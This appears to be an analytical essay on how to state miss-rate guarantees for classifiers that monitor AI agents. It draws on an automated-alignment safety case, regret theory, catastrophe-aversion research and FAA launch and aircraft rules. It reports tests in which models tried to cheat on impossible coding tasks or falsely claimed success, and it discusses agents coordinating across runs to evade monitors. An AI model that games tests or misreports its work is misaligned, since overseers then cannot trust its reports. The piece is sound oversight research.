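As a further check, Buhl and colleagues have another version of the model, trained for this purpose, debate the finished paper several times. They use the paper only if it passes every time. This should catch careless falsehoods, but repeated debates add little if the judges share a blind spot. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that a paper could mislead through its framing without containing a false statement. Debates about whether its claims are true might then find nothing wrong, and the calculation would not count the misleading framing as an error.

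*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with three of the safety case's four authors, argues that errors can build up even without a saboteur. It reasons that training on human approval removes only the errors reviewers notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, so ten papers may all depend on one false assumption. Current models do not have low error rates on hard tasks. The paper cites company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

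This weakens the safety case differently from the sabotage objection. Resets separate what the agent does in different runs, but they don't remove a mistaken belief shared by every copy of the model.

### When runs are linked or nobody notices the damage

If the agent can coordinate across runs, its errors add up. If each run has ten expected misses, errors are independent, and disaster takes at least 50 misses (Z = 50), the chance of disaster is negligible for one run, about 7% for four linked runs, and 52% for five. Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious correlations between the outputs of different runs, in case the resets don't fully prevent coordination.

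Unnoticed damage undermines the regret bound itself. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) study learners that must infer their losses from indirect feedback. They prove that how fast regret grows depends on what the feedback reveals. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret is about 1,000 in easy problems and 10,000 in hard ones. In problems they call "hopeless", it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, a learner that gets the same feedback whatever it does can never find out which of its two options is better.

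A spam filter shows how paying for information can help. For each message, the filter can either answer "spam" or "not spam" without learning whether it was right, or answer "don't know" and pay a fee to learn the truth. If the fee is at most half the cost of a mistake, the problem is easy. If the fee is higher, the problem is hard but not hopeless. For a research agent, an occasional thorough audit, such as repeating an experiment from the beginning, is the equivalent of paying the fee.

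An audit helps only if its findings are correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research consists of judgements that even experts get systematically wrong, such as how far a test of one model applies to its successor. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the error. Many small misses in research could then lead to an irreversible decision.

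### What breaks when the stakes are high

Buhl and colleagues say that two of their four claims fail in a high-stakes setting. The claim that an agent with a low error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm fails by definition, because one or a few errors are enough to cause such harm. The claim that the error rate stays low during deployment also fails, because retraining would come too late. Developers would instead have to show in advance that an agent that behaves well in training will behave the same way in deployment.

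They suggest having the agent propose many candidate actions and applying the same kind of training to those candidates before it carries any out. They think this might be enough to keep the error rate low, but would only partly repair the claim about harm. They also hope that human judges are less likely to overlook severe errors than minor ones, so that most of the remaining errors would be harmless. They are "far from confident" that these ideas will work.

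## How should a guarantee be stated for a system that faces both kinds of harm?

Suppose a company's agent attempts 200 unsafe irreversible actions a year, such as deleting a database that has no backup, and 100,000 unsafe minor ones, such as overwriting a draft. Each missed irreversible action costs the company $10 million, which is everything it has. Each missed minor action costs $200. The simplest guarantee would limit only the expected total damage from misses.

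### Expected harm as the only limit

This works whether or not misses cluster, as long as the operator multiplies the $10 million loss, which the company can suffer only once, by the chance of at least one irreversible miss.

The operator can also use expected harm to decide how strict to be with each action. If blocking an action costs $5 in delay, the operator should block it whenever the probability that it is unsafe, times the damage it would do, exceeds $5. That threshold is a probability of 2.5% for a minor action that would do $200 of damage, 1 in 10,000 for a $50,000 leak, and 1 in 2 million for a $10 million loss that could end the company. The operator doesn't have to decide whether the leak counts as a catastrophe.

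The damage figure is the weak point. A company may know roughly what it is worth, but many catastrophes have no agreed price. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes Richard Posner's attempt to value preventing human extinction. He multiplied $28 million per life by 12 billion people and got $336 quadrillion, which others consider far too low. The paper also cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot handle "fat-tailed" risks, in which larger losses become rarer so slowly that the average depends mostly on extreme cases nobody has observed.

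Calibration has the same problem, because conformal risk control requires the largest possible loss as an input. An expected loss of $200,000 a year is about $2 per unsafe action. Certifying that average takes about 5 million calibration actions if the largest possible loss is $10 million, and about 50 million if it is $100 million, even if none of those actions does any damage.

A single total also lets an operator trade one kind of harm for the other. A 1% chance of ruin and 500 expected minor misses add up to $200,000, and so do a 2% chance of ruin and no minor misses. A developer who fixed every minor error could therefore double the company's chance of ruin without changing the guaranteed total.

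Even a correct average loss can mislead. With a 1% annual chance of ruin and 500 minor misses a year, the company loses about $100,000 in 99 years out of 100 and more than $10 million in the remaining year. A company that estimated its average annual loss from the past ten years would usually find no disaster in them and arrive at half the true figure.

### Is one large loss worse than many small ones?

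Rheinberger and Treich retell a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about three environmental problems. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would deal with the third problem first. He thinks losing two thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

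Defenders of the expected-harm measure can reply that this preference is neither common nor obviously right. Rheinberger and Treich call it catastrophe aversion. Given two risks with the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person prefers the one whose death toll varies less. Of the 19 survey results they list, 13 point to the opposite preference, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one survey about the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the opposite.

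Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness. Suppose two customers share a total risk of 2%. If each independently bears 1%, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both suffer a loss, but if one bears the whole 2%, they can't both suffer one. Someone who prefers the fair split therefore has to accept a chance that both do.

Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested which consideration people put first. They asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for each of the 100 to face an independent 1% risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, which rules out more than one death. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

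The surveys are weak evidence either way, because wording alone can reverse people's answers. In a question about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the same options were described in terms of lives saved.

They also address a different problem from the company's. They consider whether the spread of possible death tolls matters when the expected number of deaths is fixed. But a company that one miss can ruin has reason to fear that miss whatever its attitude to risk.

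In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) reject every formula based only on the number of deaths, even those that give large accidents extra weight. An accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it convinces people that worse is coming. They recommend modelling those consequences in detail. For an agent, the damage from one leaked password would then include the loss of customers who leave when they hear of it.

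The best argument for a separate limit on irreversible harm is therefore practical. With that limit, the risk of ruin the company accepts doesn't depend on a doubtful estimate of the damage.

### How launch and aircraft rules combine measures

US rules for rocket launches set several limits at once. *Safety criteria*, in the government's online federal regulations (eCFR), limits the expected number of casualties (serious injuries or deaths) among the general public to 0.0001 per launch. In addition, no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

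Meeting one limit does not guarantee meeting the other. If a million people each faced a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of casualties would be one, which is 10,000 times the limit on expected casualties. If the expected number were 0.0001, one person living under the flight path could bear all of that risk, which is 100 times the individual limit.

A launch could meet both limits and still risk a disaster. Suppose a rocket has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a crowd and injuring 100 people. The expected number of casualties is 0.0001 and each person's risk is one in a million, both exactly at the limit. The rules therefore also require protection against "high consequence events". An operator can meet this requirement by having a way to abort the flight, by demonstrating enough reliability, or by keeping the *conditional* expected casualties of any foreseeable failure to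 0.001 or less.

The conditional figure is the expected number of casualties if the failure happens. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) calculates it by dividing expected casualties by the probability of the failure, which is a rearrangement of the earlier clustering equation. For the crowd, the figure is 100 casualties, and making the rocket more reliable would not change it. The FAA recommends calculating the figure for each second of flight, so that averaging over a long period doesn't hide a dangerous moment. It also recommends showing with 75% confidence that the figure is below the limit.

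For an agent, the equivalent question is how much damage a miss would do. With the hourly backup from the earlier example, deleting the database would lose an hour of data instead of costing $10 million. This estimate doesn't depend on the miss rate, so a bad calibration set can't make it wrong.

A conditional limit can also be too strict. SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on its launch rules, calls the calculation "virtually impossible" for vehicles returning from orbit, whose debris could fall across a huge area. Even a very reliable vehicle can fail the test, because the limit ignores reliability. The committee wants the FAA to require instead that the risk be "extremely remote", but the 0.001 limit was still in the regulations in August 2026. An agent whose job is to delete old databases would have the same difficulty, and its operator would have to rely on making misses improbable.

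Aircraft certification sets a separate limit for each level of severity. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate upper limits:

| Severity of the failure | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

The verbal requirement is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. The numerical requirement limits the expected number of failures per flight hour, which is the predicted failures over the fleet's life divided by its total flight hours, although the wording sounds like a limit on the chance of any failure. At the numerical limit, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would have 0.3 expected failures, and a 26% chance of at least one if failures are independent.

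That is for one type of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness gets the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing an overall target of one accident per 10 million hours among an assumed 100 types of failure, each of which could cause a fatal accident. If all 100 were at their limits, the same fleet would have 30 expected accidents. A limit for one type of failure can therefore look much more reassuring than the total.

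In addition to its numerical limits, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, two classifiers built on similar models would count as one safeguard.

### Two budgets for one agent

The company can set separate limits in the same way. It might accept a 1% chance of any miss among the 200 irreversible actions and an average of 500 misses among the 100,000 minor ones. By the union bound, the first limit is met if the miss rate is at most 0.01/200, or 1 in 20,000. For the second, the rate can be as high as 500/100,000, or 1 in 200.

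A single limit covering both kinds of harm could allow a classifier to miss every irreversible action. If it missed all 200 irreversible actions and 300 minor ones, its overall miss rate would still be only 0.5%.

One classifier can serve both budgets with two thresholds. To illustrate the size of each threshold's effect with invented figures, suppose that the scores of safe actions follow a bell curve and that the scores of unsafe actions follow an identical curve centred five standard deviations higher. Suppose also that there are 99 safe actions of each kind for every unsafe one.

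| Thresholds | Expected minor misses | Chance of any irreversible miss | Safe actions blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax for everything | 500 | 63% if independent | 76,000 |
| Strict for everything | 5 | At most 1% | 1.33 million |
| Strict for irreversible actions only | 500 | At most 1% | 79,000 |

The strict threshold blocks 13.4% of safe actions, and the lax one blocks 0.77%. Using the strict threshold only where it matters adds about 2,500 false positives a year, compared with 1.25 million if it is used everywhere.

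The system has to determine which threshold applies before it checks an action, and mistakes at that step weaken the guarantee. If it treats 1% of the unsafe irreversible actions as minor, two actions a year are checked at a miss rate of 0.5%, which adds one percentage point to the limit on the chance of any miss and doubles it. Doubtful cases should get the strict threshold because, as the "make clean" example showed, the text of a command may not show what it will delete.

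Collecting enough evidence is a bigger obstacle. Even if the classifier catches every unsafe action in the calibration set, guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 1 in 20,000 for irreversible actions requires 19,999 unsafe examples, compared with 199 for a rate of 1 in 200 for minor ones. This agent would take about 100 years to attempt that many unsafe irreversible actions, so the developer would have to write most of the examples, and they might not resemble real attempts.

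A second safeguard could be easier to justify. If a waiting period lets someone cancel 99% of the irreversible actions the classifier misses, the lax threshold is enough, because the expected number of uncancelled misses is 200 × 0.5% × 1% = 0.01. However, the 99% has to hold for the specific actions the classifier misses, and those may also fool a human reviewer.

Expected harm is still useful for checking the budgets. In the invented example, cutting the chance of an irreversible miss from 1% to 0.1% would block about 2,900 more safe actions, at a cost of $14,500. That is worth paying if the company is worth more than about $1.6 million. With $10 million at stake, the 1% budget is too loose, provided the developer can find the evidence to support a stricter one.

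### What a complete statement specifies

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret a guarantee about misses.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The event | Actions that skip the classifier can do the same harm without counting as misses. |
| The actions and period covered | At a miss rate of 1 in 20,000, the limit on the chance of any miss is 1% for 200 unsafe actions and 10% for 2,000. |
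| The quantity bounded | A 1% chance of any miss among 200 actions still allows up to two expected misses. |
| What it averages over | An average over calibration sets can hold even if the developer's own set is a bad one. |
| The dependence assumed | Assuming independent misses only lowers the 1% limit to 0.995%, so it is hardly worth the risk of being wrong. |
| The confidence | Two limits that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with at least 90%. |

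The claim "Our classifier stops 99.5% of unsafe actions with high confidence" omits which actions it covers, for how long, and what the confidence refers to. It would also be true of a classifier that missed every irreversible action in the example but stopped enough of the minor ones.

Suppose the developer has calibrated the strict threshold on 20,000 unsafe irreversible actions without a miss, and the lax one on 10,000 unsafe minor actions with 38 misses. A complete version of the claim would be:

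> This guarantee covers actions that the classifier checks during 2027. A miss is an unsafe action that it passes as safe. For the first 200 unsafe attempts to delete data permanently, move money or publish files, the chance of any miss is at most 1%, averaged over possible calibration sets and over the year's actions, with no separate confidence level. For the first 100,000 other unsafe actions, the expected number of misses is at most 500, averaged over the year's actions, with 95% confidence over calibration sets. Both limits assume that the calibration actions were drawn independently from the same population as the year's unsafe actions, but not that misses during the year are independent. Neither limit covers attackers who adapt to the classifier, and both lapse if the agent, its tools or the classifier changes.
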